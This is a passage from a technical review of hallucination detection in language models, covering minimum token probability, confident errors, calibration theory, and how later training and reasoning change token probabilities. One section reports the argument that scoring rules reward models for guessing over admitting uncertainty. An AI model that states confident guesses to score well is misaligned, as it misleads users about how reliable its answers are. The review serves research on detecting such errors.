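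In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens to detect errors by three open models. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. This is indirect evidence that token probabilities are worse at detecting common falsehoods, but the gap may also arise partly because TruthfulQA's questions are more open-ended, and wording affects token probabilities more in free prose.

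**False statements in the prompt.** A prompt can make a false answer probable even if the model has learned the right one. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which they ask Qwen2.5-7B who the US president is. Without context, it answers "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training data was collected. When the prompt falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the most likely first token becomes "Ol".

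Zhou and colleagues point out that the logit for "Ol" is 45.3, compared with 30.6 for "Joe" in the version without context. Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Applying softmax to the five tokens shown for each prompt gives "Joe" a probability of 0.98 and "Ol" more than 0.9999, so the false answer would look safer than the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a larger test on 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They had a language model rewrite each question's passage to include plausible falsehoods. They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one. The wrong answers tended to show less uncertainty than the correct answers given without a passage.

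This result supports the idea that misleading context can produce confident errors, but it doesn't measure how many of those errors the minimum-probability score would miss. The uncertainty measure depends on the size of the largest logits, and the comparison used only the most certain tokens in each answer, whereas the minimum-probability score depends on the least certain token.

A question can also contain the falsehood. Asking why golf balls are bigger than basketballs makes an answer that repeats the premise more probable.

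A wrong word can make later false statements probable. For example, GPT-3.5 called the baseball player Twila Shively a sculptor and then described her sculptures. Suppose "sculptor" had a probability of 0.30 and every token in the next sentence had at least 0.70 (invented figures). With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that scores each sentence separately would flag the first sentence and pass the second, although both are false.

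Taking the minimum over the whole text would flag the passage but would not show that the second sentence was also wrong. Varshney and colleagues repair each sentence before the model writes the next, which helps only if the first mistake has a low probability. If "sculptor" had a probability of 0.70, both sentences would pass.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues studied these errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025).

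Simhi and colleagues began with a knowledge test. Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt included three worked examples. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six attempts exactly matched the reference answer.

They then asked the same questions after one of two introductions. In the "Child" setting, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students are taking a hard test, and Bob, the weaker one, needs only half the marks to pass. This introduction contains deliberate spelling mistakes and encourages guessing. They counted a greedy answer as a hallucination if it no longer contained the correct answer. To avoid counting rephrased answers as errors, they removed synonyms and near matches, which excluded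 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations.

They measured certainty in three ways:

- The probability of the answer's first token, after skipping filler such as "The answer is".
- The difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at that position.
- Semantic entropy, based on ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Here, a lower value means more certainty.

For each measure, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes when separating hallucinations from correct answers:

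best threshold = the value of t that minimises (hallucinations with certainty above t + correct answers with certainty below t)

They calculated the threshold using equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. Otherwise, the rarer hallucinations would have had little influence on the threshold, and more of them would have gone undetected. For example, Mistral 7B produced 691 hallucinations and 18,916 correct answers on TriviaQA in the Child setting. Balancing these groups gives one miss the same weight as about 27 false alarms, so the threshold strongly favours catching errors.

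Even so, about 20% of those 691 hallucinations had a first-token probability above the best threshold of 0.5. Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with and without instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests), on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Across the three certainty measures, 10% to 40% of hallucinations had certainty above the best threshold.

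Instruction tuning shifted hallucinations toward higher probabilities. About 20% of the original Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had one of at least 0.9. A threshold that works for an untuned model could therefore miss many more errors after tuning.

#### Are these errors just noise?

When a model makes hundreds of errors, a few might score high by chance. Simhi and colleagues tested this by checking whether the same questions produced confident errors in both settings. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. They then compared it with the overlap between random samples of the same size, drawn 10,000 times from each setting's hallucinations.

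When confidence was measured by first-token probability, the overlap for Llama on TriviaQA was 27% for confident errors and 3.6% for the random draws. The difference was statistically significant for every model and dataset, so a high score was not just an accident of one prompt.

The test does not show that confident errors have a separate cause, because Llama's least confident errors also overlapped by 18%, far more than the random draws. Some of the overlap may arise because a question tends to produce similar certainty in both settings. Confident errors recurred more often than the least confident ones, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between confident errors and random draws.

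#### Some of the errors may be correct answers

The paper lists six examples of confident errors. In one, the tuned Mistral model names J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, though she wrote the book and did not publish it.

Two of the other examples may not be errors. The tuned Gemma model answered "Molly Parker" when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, but Parker played her in the 2018 remake. The untuned Gemma model called the number of species in an area "species richness". This is the standard term in ecology, although the reference answer is "biodiversity".

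Labelling mistakes of this kind could exaggerate the number of confident errors. Correct answers tend to score high, so those wrongly labelled as hallucinations will often be above the threshold. Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happened.

### Separating knowledge from certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extends this work and divides hallucinations into four categories, based on whether the model encodes the correct answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty.

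| Knowledge | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A certainty threshold can catch hesitation and informed hedging, but it misses uninformed guesses and certainty misalignment, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. *HACK* concentrates on certainty misalignment. Among hallucinations on questions that the models could answer, 9% to 43% had certainty above the best threshold, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure. For the untuned Mistral model, using first-token probability, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions.

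The knowledge test might count a lucky or unstable answer as knowledge. One check is steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards the pattern found in correct answers. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. With realistic prompts on TriviaQA, it corrected 16% to 21% of errors on questions the models could answer, compared with 5% to 6% on questions they could not. This supports the distinction between the two types of error, although most errors of both types remained.

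#### Did the prompts create the errors?

One objection to both papers is that the researchers chose prompts to induce errors. A detector's users care about errors that occur in ordinary use, which may have different causes and probabilities. *HACK* acknowledges this as a main limitation.

The paper's best answer to this objection is that ordinary prompts caused nearly as many errors. The researchers tried ten instructions to be truthful, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." They also wrote 56 prompts meant to be realistic, including simple requests for help. The table shows how often, given these prompts, the three untuned models wrongly answered questions they had passed in the knowledge test.

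| Prompts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Instructing the model to be truthful did not prevent these errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test, but after being told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

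Four people also rated the wording of some realistic prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, compared with 3.60 for prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. This is fairly weak support, because a prompt can sound neutral and still cause errors. The 56 realistic prompts also include the Child and Alice-Bob introductions, which are two of the seven groups behind the 9% to 43% range. The evidence shows that these errors occur without strange prompts, but it doesn't establish how common they are in real conversations.

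#### Most errors come from questions the model cannot answer

The 10% to 40% in the earlier paper and the 9% to 43% in *HACK* are percentages of the errors made despite knowing the answer, not of all hallucinations, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a detector's maximum recall.

On TriviaQA, Llama passed the knowledge test on 15,829 questions and failed all six attempts on 7,356. If realistic prompts caused errors on 5.2% of the questions it knew, it would make about 825 such errors, and errors on unknown questions would outnumber them by about nine to one. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives about 20 to one.

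The overall recall limit therefore depends mostly on uninformed guesses, which neither paper counts. The certainty of those guesses could be higher or lower.

*HACK* also includes a small check of its labels, in which one of 40 answers marked as hallucinations turned out to be essentially correct. If 20% of hallucinations are confident and the mislabelled answers all score high, that error rate would mean one in eight supposed confident errors is correct. The check also might not catch a reference answer that is wrong or incomplete, as in the *Lost in Space* example.

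### Confident errors among all errors

Xu and colleagues include every wrong answer, whether or not the model knew the right one, so their results are more useful for estimating the recall limit. The table uses their results when confidence is based on the probability of the generated answer. The threshold is the average confidence of correct answers on the same dataset. "Left" is the percentage of all answers that would remain wrong if someone corrected every error below the threshold.

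| Model | TriviaQA: wrong | Errors above threshold | Left | Natural Questions: wrong | Errors above threshold | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 14.6% | 68.1% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 8.3% | 61.8% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 7.3% | 45.3% | 28.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 5.6% | 39.1% | 38.2% | 14.9% |
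| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 5.8% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 15.6% |

Between 21% and 38% of errors are above the threshold, so recall could be at most 62% to 79%. The threshold also causes false alarms, because it flags every correct answer with below-average confidence.

The large models make fewer errors than the smaller ones from the same families, but a larger share of their errors is confident and therefore harder for the detector to catch. On TriviaQA, this share rises from 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 32.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The errors that remain after checking still fall from 7.3% of all answers to 5.6%.

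These tests score the probability of the whole answer rather than its minimum token probability. If that probability is the product of the token probabilities, it can't be higher than the minimum, so every error that passes a given threshold on the product would also pass it on the minimum. But correct answers would score higher on the minimum too, which would raise a threshold based on their average. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of the recall limit for minimum token probability.

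Evidence from outside the model can correct many of these errors. When Xu and colleagues gave three of the models 20 relevant passages for each TriviaQA question, the number of delusions fell by 65% to 72%. To get this benefit, a system must retrieve passages for every question, not only after a low score as FLARE does. A misleading passage can also cause new confident errors.

### Would the minimum catch more than the first token?

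Both papers by Simhi and colleagues use the probability of the first answer token. The minimum over the whole answer is never higher than this probability, so at the same threshold it would catch every error that the first-token probability catches, and perhaps some others.

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, and it answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". If "Adam" has a probability of 0.85 and "Levine" 0.40 (invented figures), a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer because the minimum is 0.40, even though the first token passes.

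In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues use the first token because they observed that later tokens often have high probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong. If so, the minimum would usually be the first token's probability, and switching to the minimum would catch few additional errors.

Other evidence suggests that many answers go wrong later. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. For each one, they added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a correct answer. The total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of errors.

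In about 80% of those cases, the model's first token fit the correct answer and the mistake came later. These late mistakes made up 35% of all errors for the largest Qwen model and 37% for the largest Llama model. The first token's probability is a poor guide to them because that token was still compatible with the right answer. The minimum token probability also covers the token where the answer goes wrong.

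It is less clear that the wrong token would have a low probability. Yeom and colleagues found that entropy at the second token was higher when that token already differed from the correct answer. This gives some support to minimum token probability as a detector, since higher entropy usually goes with lower token probabilities.

In models of 70 billion parameters or more, however, 77% to 83% of the late mistakes came after the second token. One of the paper's examples is "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist, given instead of the first US president. The second token, "Washington", still fits the correct answer, so its low entropy is little indication of how probable "Carver" was.

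The minimum also lowers the scores of some correct answers. A threshold of 0.5 might catch "Adam Levine" but also flag a correct name whose second token has a probability of 0.45. To show that the minimum detects errors better than first-token probability, a test would need to compare their recall at the same false-alarm rate. For now, the shares that Simhi and colleagues report for first-token probability are best treated as upper limits for the minimum at the same threshold.

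In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measure confidence by the entropy at the first answer token. On short factual questions, this score did at least as well as comparing the meanings of sampled answers, but they note its limits when the model is confident in a falsehood.

### Larger and newer models

Simhi and colleagues tested small models from 2024. They also tested Gemma 2 27B, whose hallucinations had similar or slightly higher certainty than those of the 9B version. The 27B model is only modestly larger, so this result doesn't show what happens in a leading commercial model.

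Yeom and colleagues cover a wider range of open models. They looked separately at errors where the first token was already wrong, although tokens that could begin the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size:

| Family | Smallest tuned model | Largest tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.31 (0.8 billion parameters) | 0.57 (72 billion) |
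| Llama | 0.33 (1 billion) | 0.49 (70 billion) |

In models without instruction tuning, the average stayed near 0.30 at every size, so size alone doesn't explain the increase. A threshold of 0.4 would catch a typical error of this kind from the smallest tuned models but miss one from the largest. These averages exclude errors where the correct answer had almost no probability, and in those cases the wrong token could be even more probable.

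They also examined 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5 9B. At each position around the point where the model gives its answer, the probability of the token it wrote had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. This tests single positions, not the minimum over the sentence, but it suggests that a written token's probability can be a weak signal even at the most important word.

Yeom and colleagues could not check closed models, because their method requires first-token probabilities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied only the answers, so it could include closed models. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

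One study counted a fact as stored if the model reproduced it in more than half of its attempts when given the text that originally came before it. The study then tested each fact with four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. For example, a model might reproduce the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

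GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A fact counted as recalled only if the model usually answered all four questions correctly, so the failure rate for a single question would be lower.

These results show that larger models also make errors despite having stored the relevant knowledge. They don't show whether the wrong answers had high token probabilities, so we can't tell from them how many of these errors a threshold would miss.

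The closest evidence on that point comes from Chauhan and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA and found that the minimum token probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A threshold low enough to accept most of the correct answers would also have accepted most of the errors.

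## Why calibration does not remove the problem

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. If 98% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.98 are true, the other 2% are false, and a detector that only flags probabilities below a lower threshold will miss them.

### A perfectly calibrated example

Suppose a model makes 10,000 factual claims, and the probability it gives to each group of claims exactly matches the share that are true.

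| Probability | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 8,000 | 7,840 | 160 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,240 | 760 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags 500 claims and catches 300 of the 760 errors, or 39%. A threshold of 0.9 catches 600 errors, or 79%, but also flags 1,400 true claims. The other 160 errors have the same probability as 7,840 true claims, so a threshold high enough to catch them would flag every claim.

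Calibration lets a user estimate the remaining risk without labelling any claims. With the threshold at 0.9, the user can expect 2% of the unflagged claims to be false. The user can also set the threshold using only the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, claims with more than a 10% chance of being false need checking, which here means those at 0.80 and 0.40. If a miss is more than 49 times as bad, the limit falls below 2% and every claim needs checking.

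The 2% is an average for one mix of claims. The 8,000 claims at 0.98 might include 7,000 about famous subjects, of which 35 are false, and 1,000 about obscure ones, of which 125 are false. The group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects would find 12.5% of the claims at 0.98 false.

### Tokens, claims and whole texts

The example assumes that each claim has a calibrated probability. Token calibration instead means that tokens the model gives a probability of 0.98 come next in natural text 98% of the time.

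Token calibration guarantees little about whether a model's output is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) point to old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated on tokens, yet they mostly generate gibberish. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts the word after "out of" from those two words alone, so it can't match the pronoun to the subject. If the two sentences are equally common, a probability of 0.5 for "her" is perfectly calibrated, but the model will choose the wrong pronoun half the time.

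Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of claims by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only the main stage of training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and their size made little difference.

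One explanation for why base models are calibrated is that training should correct miscalibration when the correction is easy. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers would reduce its training penalty, so training should already have done this. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

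Even with calibrated claims, the risk for a whole text is larger. If a text makes 20 independent claims, each with a 0.98 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is:

0.98^20 = 0.67

Suppose a text makes 20 claims, each with a calibrated probability of 0.98. If errors are independent, about one such text in three contains an error, but the lowest claim probability is still 0.98. With 50 claims, the chance that the text is fully correct falls to 0.36, and the minimum doesn't change. The share of fully correct texts also depends on how errors cluster. With 20 claims per text, 60% of texts would be fully correct if no text had more than one error, and 98% would be if all the errors fell in the same few texts. The minimum is 0.98 in both cases.

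### Why calibrated models must produce some falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model will generate false statements even if its training text contains none. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
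- Each document contains at most one such fact, and all of these facts are true.
- Far more false statements of this kind are possible than true ones.
- After training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The proof relies on facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose 20% of the training documents contain a fact that no other document mentions. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical result, implies that about 20% of new documents would contain a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

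For at least 99% of possible training sets, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact, perfect calibration and a 20% share of facts seen once, the hallucination rate is at least 19.3%. Miscalibration of five percentage points would lower this minimum to 14.3%. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

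Miscalibration here measures the mismatch between how often the model generates facts and how often they occur in natural text, not whether 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that it can be impossible to compute in practice.

The theorem leaves out many hallucinations. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. The title of a published book usually appears in many places, so invented references probably have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity. There is also no statistical reason for a summary to contradict its source, since the source is available to check.

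Kalai and colleagues add that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. They also extend the result to prompts and to training data that includes "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

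However, the theorem doesn't show that these errors are confident. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability over 365 dates, giving each about 0.3%. Any date it wrote would probably contain at least one token improbable enough for the detector to flag.

The newer proof applies a probability threshold to an easier task than detecting hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain level. They test it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. A model that writes falsehoods 10% of the time would therefore misclassify at most about 5% of the mixture. But a hallucination detector has to judge the falsehoods that the model actually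 writes, which tend to have much higher probabilities than random ones.

### Why training rewards guessing

Models are trained further after the main stage, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage them to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

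"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the minimum confidence it needs to answer, and setting the penalty for errors accordingly. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance, answering would score half a point on average, so it should answer.

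This is an argument about incentives, not a training experiment. It explains why a model might state a guess without hedging, but the guess could still contain a low-probability token. Whether the minimum token probability flags the guess depends on how later training changes the probabilities.

### What later training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards, the match was noticeably worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes instruction tuning and training on human feedback as harming calibration, even when accuracy improves.

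The type of later training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral 7B model with a version trained to imitate example answers and a version trained first on imitation and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the version trained on preferences was badly calibrated. This fits their explanation, since imitation uses the same kind of penalty as the main stage of training and preference training doesn't.

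Training a model to imitate examples can even make its token probabilities more useful for detection. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how well the average token probability ranks outputs by quality, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. After this training, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.37 for English–Afrikaans translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 for questions about passages, but it stayed near zero for arithmetic problems.

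Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If six of eight attempts are correct and rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. But if all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to correct the error. DAPO, a newer variant, discards such groups. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes more broadly that the reward depends only on correctness, so nothing in it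 specifically discourages confident errors.

This training also tends to concentrate probability, because attempts that are already frequent receive more reinforcement and become more frequent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the average entropy of a search agent's tokens fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence (the average excess of confidence over accuracy) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, which leaves less variation for separating answers with a threshold.

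Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into the objective, because a model can earn the maximum reward by giving all its probability to one correct solution. This is only part of the explanation, because a model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would earn the same reward. The objective therefore allows a model to concentrate its probability but doesn't require it.

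An experiment by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, supports this reading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect solutions. Both averages rose during training and the gap between them narrowed, so the score became worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. Adding a small reward for entropy weakened both effects, and penalizing entropy strengthened them. In another run, accuracy improved even though they kept entropy near its starting level, so better reasoning doesn't have to come with more concentrated probabilities.

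These experiments used small open models and mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell less on prompts outside the training subject, so the effect on factual questions could be smaller. But Simhi and colleagues' results on instruction-tuned models, described earlier, suggest that later training can make factual errors more confident too.

To improve calibration, Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each solution and rewarded that statement separately. This lowered the calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as GRPO. But the improvement is in the stated confidence, so a detector that uses the solution's token probabilities wouldn't benefit directly.

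### When the model reasons before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer's token probability then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. To find the probability of an answer given only the question, one would have to average over all the ways the model might have reasoned:

p(answer | question) = sum over reasoning texts r of p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

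Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 60% of attempts and to 48 in the other 40%, and after reaching a number, the model assigns it a probability of 0.99 as the answer. Given only the question, the probability that the model answers 42 is about 0.60. But a detector that measures the answer's probability in a single attempt gets 0.99 for either number.

Nakkiran and colleagues observed this kind of variation when base models reasoned through school math problems. The most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples, so by that measure the models were underconfident. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

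*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects, first asking for only a letter and then for step-by-step reasoning followed by a letter. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Part of the overall increase could reflect better answers, so Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Reasoning could not have changed accuracy on these questions, but calibration error still rose in all seven models. It rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested.

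Even flawed reasoning can raise the probability of the answer that follows it. Asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, one model wrongly described bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. Its probability for that choice was about ten percentage points higher than without reasoning. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer letter with a probability of 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 after correct reasoning. The probability can therefore still carry some information about whether the answer is correct, but a threshold of 0.9 would miss this error.

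*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured the effect on error detection in models that answer questions about images. The table shows how well the probability of the final answer ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is in brackets. The first two columns use the same Qwen3-VL-8B model, and the third uses a version trained to reason.

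| Task | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 (79%) | 0.23 (76%) | 0.12 (77%) |
| General knowledge | 0.53 (56%) | 0.24 (52%) | 0.11 (56%) |
| Expert questions | 0.45 (38%) | 0.12 (46%) | 0.36 (57%) |
| Mathematics | 0.43 (64%) | 0.22 (70%) | 0.01 (80%) |

On mathematics, the model trained to reason made far fewer errors, but its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding the ones that remained. On expert questions, the probabilities lost much less of their ability to identify errors.

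Welch and colleagues think the reasoning makes the answer predictable before the model writes it. To test this, they took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the final answer also appeared in the reasoning, masked every earlier mention of it, and recalculated the final answer's probability. The ranking result rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers hadn't changed, so better accuracy can't explain the increase.

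Masking the answer also helped on mathematics, but masking random tokens made things considerably worse, perhaps because it removed necessary steps. The general-knowledge test is therefore the clearer evidence.

Models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares trial answers at each step with the final answer in five models. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. Any uncertainty about the answer may therefore appear hundreds of tokens before the model writes its final answer.

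### Low probabilities within the reasoning

Including the reasoning in the minimum would cover those earlier doubts, but also many harmless choices. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. The top 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about the same as a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

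The most uncertain positions often held words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which connect steps or begin new ones. Wang and colleagues call them forks because the reasoning can continue in different directions. When they lowered the temperature only at high-entropy positions, the model solved noticeably fewer problems, while lowering it elsewhere did less harm. Uncertainty at these points seems to help the model find solutions, so it is not always a sign of error.

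*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution. Many of the others reflect different ways to phrase a step or carry out a calculation. A correct step can therefore contain a low-probability token because it could have been phrased differently, and the detector may wrongly flag it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove these uncertain positions. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DAPO and found that about 87% of its highest-entropy positions were also among the base model's. This is compatible with the fall in entropy under GRPO because DAPO allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, a setting that Jin and colleagues found prevented the fall.

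A 5,000-token solution would contain about 1,000 high-entropy positions at the rate Wang and colleagues measured. Its minimum token probability would almost certainly fall below 0.5 whether or not the answer was right, which is an extreme case of the length effect described earlier.

In an invented example, a model assigns a probability of 0.15 to "wait", 0.70 to a mistaken multiplication and 0.99 to the resulting wrong answer. A detector that flags any text whose minimum is below 0.5 would flag this solution, but only because of "wait", and it would also flag a correct solution containing "wait" at the same probability. Checking only the final answer would miss the error. Checking only the numbers in the reasoning would avoid the false alarm from "wait", but it would still miss the mistaken multiplication, because 0.70 is above the threshold.

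## Signals that can replace or supplement the minimum

The minimum uses only one token probability from a response. Using the others as well can reduce false alarms, but it does little to catch errors in which every token was likely. Detecting those errors requires other information, such as further answers to the same question, the model's internal computations, a second model or outside evidence.

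### Averaging over a short window

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, average the probabilities of every three neighbouring tokens and take the lowest average:

score = lowest value of (p1 + p2 + p3) / 3 over all runs of three tokens

The rationale for averaging probabilities over a window of tokens is that a false name or date usually covers several tokens, while a single improbable token is often harmless. Suppose a correct name contains one token at 0.30 and all its neighbours have 0.95, while a false date has tokens at 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. The minimum ranks the name as riskier, since 0.30 is below 0.45. A three-token window ranks the date as riskier, because its average is 0.50 and the name's is 0.73.

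Averaging also misses some errors that the minimum catches. A model's uncertainty about a name often shows only in the probability of the first token, as in the "Joe Biden" example. If a false name has a first token at 0.30 and two later tokens at 0.95, its average is also 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 on the average would miss it.

Qiao and colleagues tested different window sizes. A window of one token gives the minimum token probability, so their results compare the minimum directly with longer windows. The table shows their AUROC results averaged over two Llama 2 and two Qwen2.5 models. The last column is EigenScore, which measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning.

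| Dataset | One token (the minimum) | Three tokens | Eight tokens | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| CoQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

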